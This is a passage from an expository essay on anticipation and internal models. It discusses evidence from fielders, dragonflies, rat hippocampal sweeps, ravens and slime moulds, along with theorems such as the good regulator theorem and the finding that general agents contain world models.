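The first agent could make progress when a move made the arrangement look more like the target. Longer problems may require moves that temporarily make the arrangement look less like the target, and an agent that judges only the next outcome has no reason to make them. The second agent could plan as many as 64 moves ahead within milliseconds.

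These results show that a system with an accurate model can reach distant goals much more efficiently if it works backwards from them. They provide less evidence about active inference itself, because engineers have long used backwards induction, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge, and the study compared two versions of their own agent, not their agent with other planners that use backwards induction. Friston and colleagues also supplied the intended states themselves, so the method shows how an agent can pursue a goal it has been given, but not how an organism comes to have one. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly object that Hohwy's account takes an agent's goals for granted.

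Planning also depends on having the right states in the model. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference, like every other framework in cognitive science, has yet to explain how a mind picks out what is relevant from everything it might consider. This is close to the frame problem that Riegler raised against inner models. The Tower of Hanoi agent didn't face this problem, because its world consisted only of 360 arrangements. But before the owner of the stone house could plan for the power cut, she had to realise that a notice from the electricity company was relevant to how warm her walls would be on Friday night.

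## Evidence from people and animals

Unlike the programmers of a simulated rodent, biologists who study a fielder, a dragonfly or a raven have to infer the mechanism from behaviour, recordings of brain activity and the effects of experimental interventions. For most of the best-known cases of animal foresight, someone has proposed a rival explanation that involves no forecasting.

### Catching a fly ball

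In 1968 Seville Chapman showed that a baseball fielder can run to a high fly ball and arrive just as it comes down without working out where it will land.

Ignore air resistance. Let the ball leave the bat with horizontal speed v and upward speed w, so that it lands after a time T = 2w/g, where g is gravity. Its height at time t is

h = wt − gt²/2 = gt(T − t)/2

and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon is its height divided by that distance:

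tan α = [ gt(T − t)/2 ] / [ v(T − t) ] = gt / 2v

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows at a constant rate, g/2v. Seen from anywhere else on the ball's line, its growth speeds up or slows down. The table gives the tangent for a ball with v and w both 20 metres per second, which lands after 4.1 seconds, about 82 metres from the bat.

| Where the observer stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
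|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m too close to the batter | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| At the landing point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A fielder who sees the tangent speeding up should therefore move back, and one who sees it slowing down should run in. Suppose he runs so that it grows at some constant rate c. His distance D from the point directly below the ball then satisfies h/D = ct, which gives

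D = g(T − t) / 2c

This reaches zero at time T, whatever c is, so he meets the ball as it lands without having a value for T, v, g or the landing point. If he started 10 metres too far back, he would run in at a steady speed of about 2.5 metres per second. This method, called *optical acceleration cancellation*, produces anticipatory behaviour through reactive control of an image.

*Paradoxical popups* (2008) reports that studies of fielders support this method for balls hit straight towards them, and that it also fits how dogs catch Frisbees and works in mobile robots. Some of the best evidence comes from fielders' mistakes. A ball hit almost straight up with a lot of spin can loop near the top of its flight, so an infielder using the optical method would run one way and then back again. Professional players do stagger about under such balls. A fielder with an accurate model of how spinning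 balls fly would not, although one with a poor model might.

People also predict. Mary Hayhoe and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they threw a ball to each other with one bounce. The catcher's eyes jumped ahead to the place on the floor where the ball would bounce. A rule for controlling the ball's image can't explain why someone looks at a bare patch of floor. When the researchers switched to a bouncier ball without warning, catchers adjusted within a few throws. Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts in orbit catch a ball that moved at constant speed. The astronauts got ready too early, as if gravity were going to speed the ball up. They seem to have misrepresented the ball's future by using a model of gravity that works on Earth.

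The two explanations are less opposed than they seem. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) simulates a catcher who plans under uncertainty, using model predictive control to catch the ball with little effort. The catcher sees less well away from the centre of gaze and runs more slowly backwards than forwards.

In one test the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds, and the simulated catcher started about six metres from where it would land. The catcher watched the ball all the way, and the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grew at a constant rate. The catcher's path also fitted three other rules that researchers had proposed for human fielders, about as precisely as people's paths do. In a harder test the catcher had to run about 14 metres in three seconds to a point behind it. It turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round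 again near the end, as good outfielders are known to do. None of the four rules described this run, even in the last moments when the catcher was watching the ball again.

Belousov and colleagues then varied the catcher's reaction time and how predictable the ball's flight was. With long delays and a predictable ball, the catcher ran straight to the expected landing point. When the ball was less predictable, the catcher kept turning round to look at it. A fielder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds can rely on watching a ball that is in the air for three seconds, but the catcher behind home plate has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction.

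The simulated catcher's behaviour in the easy test is described as reactive, but the catcher used a model throughout. A path that fits the optical rule is therefore poor evidence that a fielder has no model. The result also doesn't show that fielders calculate an optimal plan, because practice could lead them to the same path. An animal's goal also matters. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way to pursue a target and finds that it shifts from prediction towards chasing when the pursuer is penalised for being far from the target along the way. An animal may therefore chase simply because it has more reason to stay close.

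### Dragonflies and other hunters

According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue. They fly towards where their prey will be, while keeping its image on the sharpest part of the eye. This is difficult because every turn of the body sweeps the image across the eye. If the prey moves 3 degrees to the right while the body turns 20 degrees to the right, the head has to turn 17 degrees to the left relative to the body to hold the image still.

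In a 2015 study, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues put markers on dragonflies and filmed the movements of the head and body separately as the insects chased real and artificial prey. Most of the manoeuvres did not follow a change in the prey's motion, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*. The head compensated for the body's turns within about 4 milliseconds, whereas a dragonfly takes about 50 to react when the prey swerves. The head's movement is therefore too fast to be a reaction to the image slipping. If the body were turning at 500 degrees per second, the image would slip by 25 degrees in 50 milliseconds but only 2 degrees in 4. Mischiati's group concluded that dragonflies predict both the prey's motion and how their own movements will shift the image, and use vision mainly to correct for surprises.

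The timing rules out visual feedback, but not every kind of feedback. An earlier conference abstract by Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, reported that the prey's image drifted by about 5 degrees relative to the head and 13 relative to the body. It left open whether the head's movements came from prediction or from sense organs that register the position of the body. Even if they came from prediction, the dragonfly would be cancelling the effects of its own turn, much as the counting rule allows only for heat already sent. This would be a very limited kind of foresight, since it involves no forecast of anything the dragonfly doesn't cause.

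The dragonfly's flight path is weaker evidence of a model than its head movements are. The same review notes that the recorded paths fit several guidance rules equally well. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes the steering as maintaining three conditions: the prey stays directly overhead, the body points the way the prey is flying, and the head looks straight at the prey. When the prey deviates, the dragonfly restores these conditions.

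A still simpler rule works for two other hunters. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, reconstructed the flights of a robber fly and a killer fly in three dimensions and compared them with three guidance rules. Only *proportional navigation* matched the timing and size of the turns:

rate of turn = N × rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates

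If the line of sight from a fly to its prey stops rotating while the distance between them shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the fly doesn't need to turn. N, the ratio of the fly's turning rate to the rotation rate of the line of sight, was about 3 for the robber fly and about 1.5 for the killer fly, with delays of about 28 and 18 milliseconds respectively. Neither fly has to predict where it will meet its prey. This doesn't refute Mischiati's conclusion about dragonflies, which are different insects, but it shows that flying to a future meeting point is not in itself a sign of prediction.

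Gaze may be a better test because, as with the bouncing ball, a rule for steering can't easily explain why an animal looks where its target has yet to arrive. *Predictive saccades and decision making in the beetle-predating saffron robber fly* presents evidence that this fly directs its gaze predictively while deciding whether a passing insect is a beetle. The paper distinguishes predicting the sensory effects of one's own movement, which even fruit flies do, from predicting where an independent target will be, which it argues requires an internal model. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* found that pursuit by fish was most consistent with a combination of feedback and separate forecasts of the prey's motion and the fish's own.

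### Forward sweeps in the rat hippocampus

All these forecasts reach at most a few seconds ahead. A rat at a junction in a maze has to deal with places it cannot see, and researchers can record brain activity that seems to represent those places. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in a particular part of the maze, so researchers can estimate a location from the cells that are firing at a given moment.

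Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second when a rat is in the left arm of a maze and twice a second when it is in the right, and another cell does the reverse. If the first cell fires once in a brief interval and the second stays silent, this activity is ten times as likely under "left" as under "right". If the two arms were equally probable beforehand, the decoded probability of "left" is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the rat is still standing at the junction, the decoded location is an arm it has not entered on this run.

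Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, found that as rats made a decision, the location decoded from their neural activity swept forward down one path and then the other, running ahead of the rat more than behind it. Miłkowski builds his main example of a checkable anticipation on findings like these. The rats may have been imagining each path before choosing, but decoding alone gives the researcher an explanatory representation and doesn't show that the rat uses it. Showing that requires further evidence.

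Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tied the sequences more closely to behaviour. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. On alternate searches the chocolate was in a home well, which stayed the same all day but changed the next day. On the other searches it was in a well the rat could not know in advance. For the first 19 trials of each day this unknown well was different each time, so every journey home was a new combination of start and goal.

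While a rat sat still, its place cells often fired in sequences that traced a path of 40 to 199 centimetres in about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from home ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, even though the rats had spent more time in some other places. They also matched the rat's next path better than the one it had just taken, including for the new combinations. Before journeys to somewhere other than home, the sequences represented home less strongly.

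Habit cannot explain these results, because the routes were new. But the results are still correlations. A separate process might choose the route and also shape the sequence, so the sequence could predict the route without guiding the choice. Some interventions suggest that the sequences do play a causal role. Pfeiffer and Foster report that other researchers used electrical stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which such sequences occur. In awake rats, this impaired memory for the current trial but not for what stayed fixed across trials.

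The sweeps during movement, which are closer to what Johnson and Redish saw, have been harder to interpret. They follow the theta rhythm, a cycle of activity that repeats about eight times a second. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity alternated between two upcoming paths on successive cycles, as it might if the animal were comparing its options. But Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, point out that these sweeps did not predict which way the rat went, and propose a simpler origin for the alternation.

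The entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, produces sweeps of its own that point alternately left and right of the direction the animal is facing. Nakano and colleagues simulated a rat running up a T-shaped maze with such sweeps, angled 20 degrees to each side. The simulated sweeps took no account of the maze's walls, but standard decoding still turned them into journeys down the left arm and then the right. In real recordings, sweeps in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus alternated together, with the entorhinal cortex leading. They did so on return journeys, and even at corners where the rat could turn only one way. A rat has no options to compare at such a corner, so alternation elsewhere is not evidence that it is comparing options.

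Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied where the sweeps point. Their rats crossed a honeycomb of platforms towards an unmarked goal. At each stage a rat waited about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, then chose one. It often had to take an indirect route, so the goal was in a different direction from the one it was moving or facing. Across 137,651 sweeps from five rats, the sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. After experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps of the four rats tested pointed more towards the new goal than the old one.

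These sweeps seem to indicate where the goal is, which a rat could use to choose between whichever two platforms it was offered. They do not predict the rat's next movement. Their direction did not correlate with where the rat moved next, and they still tended towards the goal when the rat moved away from it. In the last five seconds of waiting, the sweeps pointed towards the goal more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. That comparison is based on five animals, and attention might improve both a rat's sweeps and its choices without either causing the other.

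Other findings limit what researchers can conclude about the hippocampus. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples without Place Field Accumulation or Goal-Oriented Theta Sequences* reports, as its title indicates, goal-directed activity of the kind Pfeiffer and Foster found but not of the kind Yu's group later found. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, a study of six rats, the cells fired differently for two routes to the same place. A researcher could decode the rat's destination from this activity, but only because it reflected the route. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found that firing over the course of a run predicted the rat's choice of arm well before the junction, but this does not show that the firing caused the choice.

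*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* presents the most direct challenge. It reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus is not functioning. Novel routes alone therefore do not show that hippocampal sequences guide the animal. The sequences may matter most when the goal itself changes, as it did every day in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, and disrupting them there would be a good test.

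### Ravens that save tools

The debate about ravens concerns planning over hours rather than seconds. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that five ravens could plan for tool use and for barter. The birds learned to get food out of a box by dropping a stone tool into it. The experimenters took the box away and later offered each bird a tray with the tool and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the choice or, in some trials, 17 hours after. In another version the useful object was a token that a person would later exchange for food. The ravens mostly chose the useful object and kept it until they could use it. They would also pass up a small piece of food on the tray for the tool.

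Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that the tool and the token had earned the birds food many times during training, whereas the useless objects had not. A raven might pick the tool because it had come to value the tool, without thinking of the box. The 17-hour delay doesn't rule this out, because a bird that acts on a stored value doesn't have to look ahead to choose correctly.

Johan Lind tested the objection in 2018 by simulating the experiment, together with an earlier one on apes, using a model of associative learning. The model stores a value v for each action in a situation and a value w for each situation. If action B in situation S leads to situation S′, where u is any immediate reward, the values change by

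Δv(S, B) = a [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

Δw(S) = a [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

The rate a sets how fast the learner changes. The important term is w(S′), which allows a situation that has led to food to reinforce the action that came before it.

Suppose food is worth 10, a is 0.5, and all values start at zero. A simulated bird takes the tool, meets the box and gets food.

| Trial | Value of taking the tool | Value of the box |
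|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 |

On the first trial the food raises only the value of the box. From then on the box raises the value of taking the tool. After four trials the bird would prefer the tool to a piece of food worth 5, which looks like self-control. In this kind of learning, called payoff anticipation or model-free learning, the bird stores only values learned from past sequences of events. It has no record that the tool leads to the box or that the box leads to food.

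Lind's simulated animals reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and he concluded that associative learning might account for the results completely. If so, the experiments cannot rule out associative learning. But the simulations do not show that ravens learn this way, because a raven that imagined facing the box the next day would also have chosen the tool.

### Slime moulds and microbes

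The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons, but it can prepare for a regular event. Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed it to three spells of cold, dry air at equal intervals, and it slowed down each time. When a fourth spell was due, they kept the air warm and moist, and the mould often slowed down anyway. Something inside the organism must have kept time, since there was no cold, dry air to trigger the slowing.

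In *Cognition without neurons*, Bruna and Gyllingberg (2025) model a lattice of 48 nodes, each with an energy level and a target for it. When a node has too little energy, it strengthens its incoming connections and lowers its target. When it has too much, it weakens those connections and raises its target. The target therefore has both directions of fit, since the node adjusts its energy to suit the target and also adjusts the target to suit its energy. No part of the model compares a prediction with what happens.

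An input to every node of the lattice switched on and off for 500 steps and then stopped. At the next step, when the input would have been on, the lattice entered almost exactly the state it used to enter with the input on. Averaged over 100 simulations, the correlation was close to 1 with the "on" state and about 0.2 with the "off" state. The activity faded after that one step. This is a minimal kind of anticipation, and the model was not meant to reproduce the slime mould's biology in detail. Bruna and Gyllingberg also mention an electrical circuit that imitates the mould's behaviour. Such a mechanism can continue a rhythm, as a circadian clock does, but it cannot respond to information that the next cold spell will come early.

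Bacteria can prepare without keeping time. In the gut, *Escherichia coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before it meets another sugar, maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2009 that lactose switches on some of the genes for digesting maltose, so the bacteria are ready when maltose arrives. They then grew bacteria for hundreds of generations with lactose but no maltose, and the descendants lost this early response. The response adapted to the changed conditions through natural selection, without any single bacterium revising an expectation.

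### Manipulations that separate the explanations

Success under familiar conditions fits too many mechanisms, so researchers have to change something. Three changes are especially useful.

| Change | What it can tell apart | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| A new goal | Working out what to do from repeating what paid before | Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well daily; Yu and colleagues switched the goal for four rats |
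| A changed outcome | Using knowledge of consequences from using a stored value or a fixed response | Hayhoe's bouncier ball; McIntyre's astronauts; Mitchell's bacteria |
| A removed cue | Relying on an inner state from responding to present input | Saigusa's missing cold spell; the ravens' absent box; the simulated catcher of Belousov and colleagues, when it looks away |

Removing a cue is the easiest test to pass, and slime moulds and ravens both pass it. Passing shows that behaviour depends on something internal, but not whether that is a rhythm, a stored value or a forecast. Giving the animal a new goal is a more demanding test, but the animal must act before it has had time to learn new values, as with the lowered target in the room example. This is why the first journeys of each day matter so much in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment.

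Changing an outcome tests foresight best when the animal learns of the change separately from the action. The 2017 experiments did not include this test of the ravens' choice of tool. In such a test, a trained bird would visit the box three times without the tool and find that the box is broken and gives no food. In the simulated bird, these visits lower the value of the box from 9.4 to about 1.2, but the value of taking the tool stays at 6.9 because the bird has not taken the tool since the box broke. The simulated bird would therefore still choose the tool on the first trial when offered the tray the next day. A raven that chooses by working out what the tool will be good for should leave it on the tray.

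## Whether a competent agent must contain a model

The simulated bird picks the right tool without any record that the tool leads to the box. It can do this because it has only one task, which never changes. Several researchers have tried to prove that such shortcuts work only up to a point, and that a system that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. The competence of a raven or a robot would then be evidence that it contains a model, even if nobody had looked inside it. But the theorems use "model" to mean quite different things, only some of which are inside the system.

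### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof that a competent agent must contain a model is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that modelling is a necessary part of regulation, and that a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently must form models of its environment as it learns.

In their setting, an event s in the system and an action r of the regulator together determine an outcome z. The events have fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes vary least, as measured by their entropy:

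H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose a gust cools the room by 3 degrees half the time, and the heater has two identical elements, each able to add 3 degrees. If the controller does nothing, the room is at 20 degrees half the time and at 17 the other half, and the entropy is one bit. If it runs one element whenever there is a gust, the room is always at 20 and the entropy is zero.

The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event with two actions that have different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one action to the other can make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. Its action is then a function of the event, r = h(s). A controller that chooses between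 its two elements at random during gusts is optimal but needlessly complex, and the simplest optimal controller always uses the same element during gusts.

"Model" here means only the function h, which relates events to actions and need not correspond to any part of the regulator. The wired controller, which sends heat whenever its sensor detects a draught, has such a function. The function can even be constant. If closing a shutter keeps the room at 20 with or without a gust, the best controller always closes the shutter, and by this definition it models the weather. The measure of success also doesn't include the target, so a controller that always keeps the room at 23 has an entropy of zero too.

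Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof changes the problem without saying so. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that gets information about disturbances, but their mathematics lets it respond directly to the state of the system, as if it had perfect knowledge. A regulator that receives the state as input does not need to reconstruct it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that people still debate whether Conant and Ashby proved the claim in their title.

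Before stating their theorem, Conant and Ashby in effect distinguish feedback from feedforward control, a distinction that bears more directly on foresight than the theorem does. In their example, when ice-cold air is blown past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin. Like the controller with a wind gauge, the cow does this without a forecast. They conclude that regulation by error can never be perfect, whereas regulation by the cause of the error can be, at least in principle.

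### Keeping information for an unknown task

Wentworth first gives the regulator imperfect information and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two inputs give the same probabilities for the state of the system, the regulator faces the same problem in both cases, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way, and its action is a function of those probabilities. Wentworth was unsure whether the result also holds for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* presents a proof of a version for entropy. But the result shows only that the regulator acts as if it had calculated the probabilities, and it may do this without calculating anything.

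Wentworth splits the information into two rounds, with a limited memory between them, to get a model inside the regulator. Suppose a controller receives one of four possible bulletins at six, stores something, and acts at ten on what it stored. One bulletin implies a 0.9 chance of frost, two differently worded ones imply 0.6, and the last implies 0.2. If heating is always worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 0.5, the controller only has to store "start" or "wait".

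Now suppose that the householder decides at nine how much she minds a cold room. On some nights heating is worthwhile above a 0.4 chance of frost, and on others only above 0.75. The controller must then store something different for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, because for any two of them, at least one of these thresholds makes the best action differ. A controller that uses as little memory as possible will not also store which of the two 0.6 bulletins it heard, so what it stores corresponds exactly to the probability of frost.

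Wentworth's theorem generalises this. It applies to a regulator that decides optimally, receives information in more than one round, keeps as little of it as possible, and may face a rich enough set of tasks. Such a regulator's memory must match the probabilities of the system's states given the earlier information. This is the lowered-target test in mathematical form, since a forecast is worth keeping when its use is not yet known.

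The model here is in the memory, and the regulator does use it, because the bulletin can affect the heater only through what the controller stored. But the match is only one-to-one. The controller could store one of three arbitrary marks and a short list of what to do for each, which falls well short of the structural resemblance that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require of a representation. The assumption about memory is also strong, since a controller with spare memory could store the whole bulletin.

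### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that seem to have no model. It treats the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other at each step. An observer chooses a *good set*, the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the pair never leaves once it is there.

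A thermostat can illustrate the proof. Suppose the room gains a degree at each step when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, its temperature goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and then repeats. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, the room is at 20 or 21.

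An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. These beliefs change as they should. From 19 or 20 with the heater on, the room must go to 20 or 21. If the sensor registers 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21". If the sensor doesn't register 21, the room must be at 20, and the belief remains "19 or 20". This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget. They prove that an observer can always construct consistent beliefs for a good regulator, and that the agent's goal is satisfied in every state it believes possible.

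Whether the thermostat has these beliefs is a separate question. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how to interpret its success. If the householder will accept anything from 18 to 22 degrees, for example, the observer can keep the beliefs above or choose vaguer ones, 18 to 21 when the heater is on and 19 to 22 when it is off. Both sets are consistent, and nothing about the thermostat makes one more correct than the other. The work is part of a programme to formalise Dennett's intentional stance, and Virgo and colleagues share his view that the pattern which makes an interpretation possible is real.

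Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so it is a good regulator and, under the theorem, has a belief. But it has only one state, so the belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with each clue. They think many organisms and robots fall somewhere in between, and that any theorem of this sort has to allow for such differences. This is a sensible answer to the counterexamples, but it means that good regulation alone is no evidence of an interesting model. The thermostat's model is less trivial than the doorstop's, but the thermostat still has no foresight.

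### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the *internal model principle*, a theorem about controllers that have to remove an error completely and keep doing so when details of the system change slightly. Roughly, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose that a steady draught takes one degree from the room at every step, and that the controller sends half the current shortfall. The room settles at 18, where half the shortfall exactly replaces the loss. A stronger response would bring it closer to 20 but never all the way, because at 20 there is no shortfall and the rule sends nothing. The controller needs something that keeps the heat coming when the error is zero. With e for the shortfall, it can add a running total, I:

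u(t) = e(t)/2 + I(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + e(t)/10

The total keeps changing until the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20, with I equal to 1. Engineers call such a total an *integrator*. Once the error is zero, the total follows the rule I(t+1) = I(t), which is also the rule for a constant draught, d(t+1) = d(t). That shared rule is the internal model, and it is in the way the controller's state changes.

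A fixed extra degree of heat would also cancel this draught, but unlike the integrator, it would not adjust if the draught doubled. Still, the integrator does not measure the draught. If the heater delivers only 90% of the commanded heat, the room still returns to 20, but the integrator's total settles at about 1.11 while the draught is still 1. The principle therefore guarantees that the controller shares the disturbance's pattern over time, but not that any of its states indicates the disturbance's size.

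This falls some way short of foresight, because the integrator responds to a draught only after the room has begun to cool. To cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period. Once the oscillator was in step with the heat loss, the controller could supply heat before each night's error appeared. It would anticipate a regular change, as a circadian clock does, but not a single gust.

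Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so loosely that they cover systems that use no such model. The objection is stronger against Conant and Ashby's theorem, where the model can be a constant function, than against the internal model principle, where the integrator is at least an inner state that affects the heater. One can still ask whether the integrator's total represents a lasting draught or only adds up past errors, which is much the same question as whether the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed.

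### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reject the good regulator theorem as evidence, partly because its "model" can be a constant function. They define a *world model* more strictly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the terms of the stone house example, it covers how the world would be if the agent took a given action.

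The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and chooses without randomness. It receives goals, such as reaching a certain state immediately or eventually, which can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its *failure rate*.

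To see how one can recover a probability, suppose that an old burner lights 7 times in 10 when someone presses the ignition. An experimenter who does not know this gives an agent a choice of two goals:

- switch on a lamp now, then press the ignition on ten occasions and have the burner light at most k times;
- ring a bell now, then press the ignition on ten occasions and have the burner light more than k times.

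The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. When k is 6, "at most 6" has a probability of 0.35 and "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so an optimal agent rings the bell. When k is 7, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it switches on the lamp. Because the agent changes its choice at 7 out of 10, the experimenter estimates the probability as 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could change its choice at 6, 7 or 8.

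For an agent that meets the conditions at depth n, with P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each press counts as two steps, one for getting to the burner and pressing and one for the result, and the lamp or bell adds another. Ten presses therefore make a goal of depth 21, and a hundred make one of depth 201. For the burner, the largest possible errors are:

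| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Ten times as many presses reduce the bound by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must reflect the probability fairly accurately if it does so at great depth. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. For an event that occurs once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 201 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability.

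The bound gives no information at depth 1, where n − 1 is zero, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method would do better. An agent that only has to do as well as possible at the next step needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. It should press the ignition whether the burner lights 7 times in 10 or 9 times in 10, provided nothing else works better. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about them. With deeper goals, the agent has to compare numbers of successes, so the better choice depends on the probability itself.

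Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, with goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. But each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model the agent is known to have, but does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

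### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent can achieve a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about the burner. If it tosses a coin to choose between the lamp and the bell, and then does its best, it succeeds half the time whatever the probability is. The best possible agent can succeed at most twice as often, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half.

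Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose that an optimal agent would rather aim for three lightings in a row than for one failure, but would rather aim for one failure than for four lightings in a row. If q is the probability that the burner fails to light, then

(1 − q)⁴ ≤ q ≤ (1 − q)³

so q lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. These two choices alone place the probability of lighting between 0.68 and 0.72.

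The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent can satisfy the conditions by wandering at random until it happens to take the right action in the right state. It only has to get its first choice right, between the lamp and the bell. It may even achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has.

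The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without its choices reflecting anything about the world's probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also be false if the agent is penalized for taking a long time. Both points matter for animals and robots, which have to act on what they can sense and seldom have unlimited time.

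### Recoverable and consulted models

An agent that passes the burner test could be a list of eleven entries, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. The first seven are "bell" and the last four are "lamp". The experimenter counts the bells and gets 0.7. Given a value of k, the agent looks up one entry and acts on it. It never uses the point where the entries change from "bell" to "lamp", and it has no state that stands for 0.7. The experimenter can recover the model from the agent's policy, the rule that determines its choices, even though the agent does not consult that model.

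Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In this respect the policy is like Hutto and Myin's tree rings, which a forester can read although the tree does not use them.

The argument from size that applied to the lookup table also applies here, since according to Cifuentes the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. The single number 0.7 would replace a separate switching point for each number of presses, such as 7 for ten presses and 70 for a hundred. This makes it likely that the agent consults a model, but only with a premise about memory that the theorem doesn't contain. Wentworth's theorem does include such a premise, which is that an agent's decisions about many tasks all have to pass through the same small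 store. Any information about the burner that those decisions require must then be in that store.

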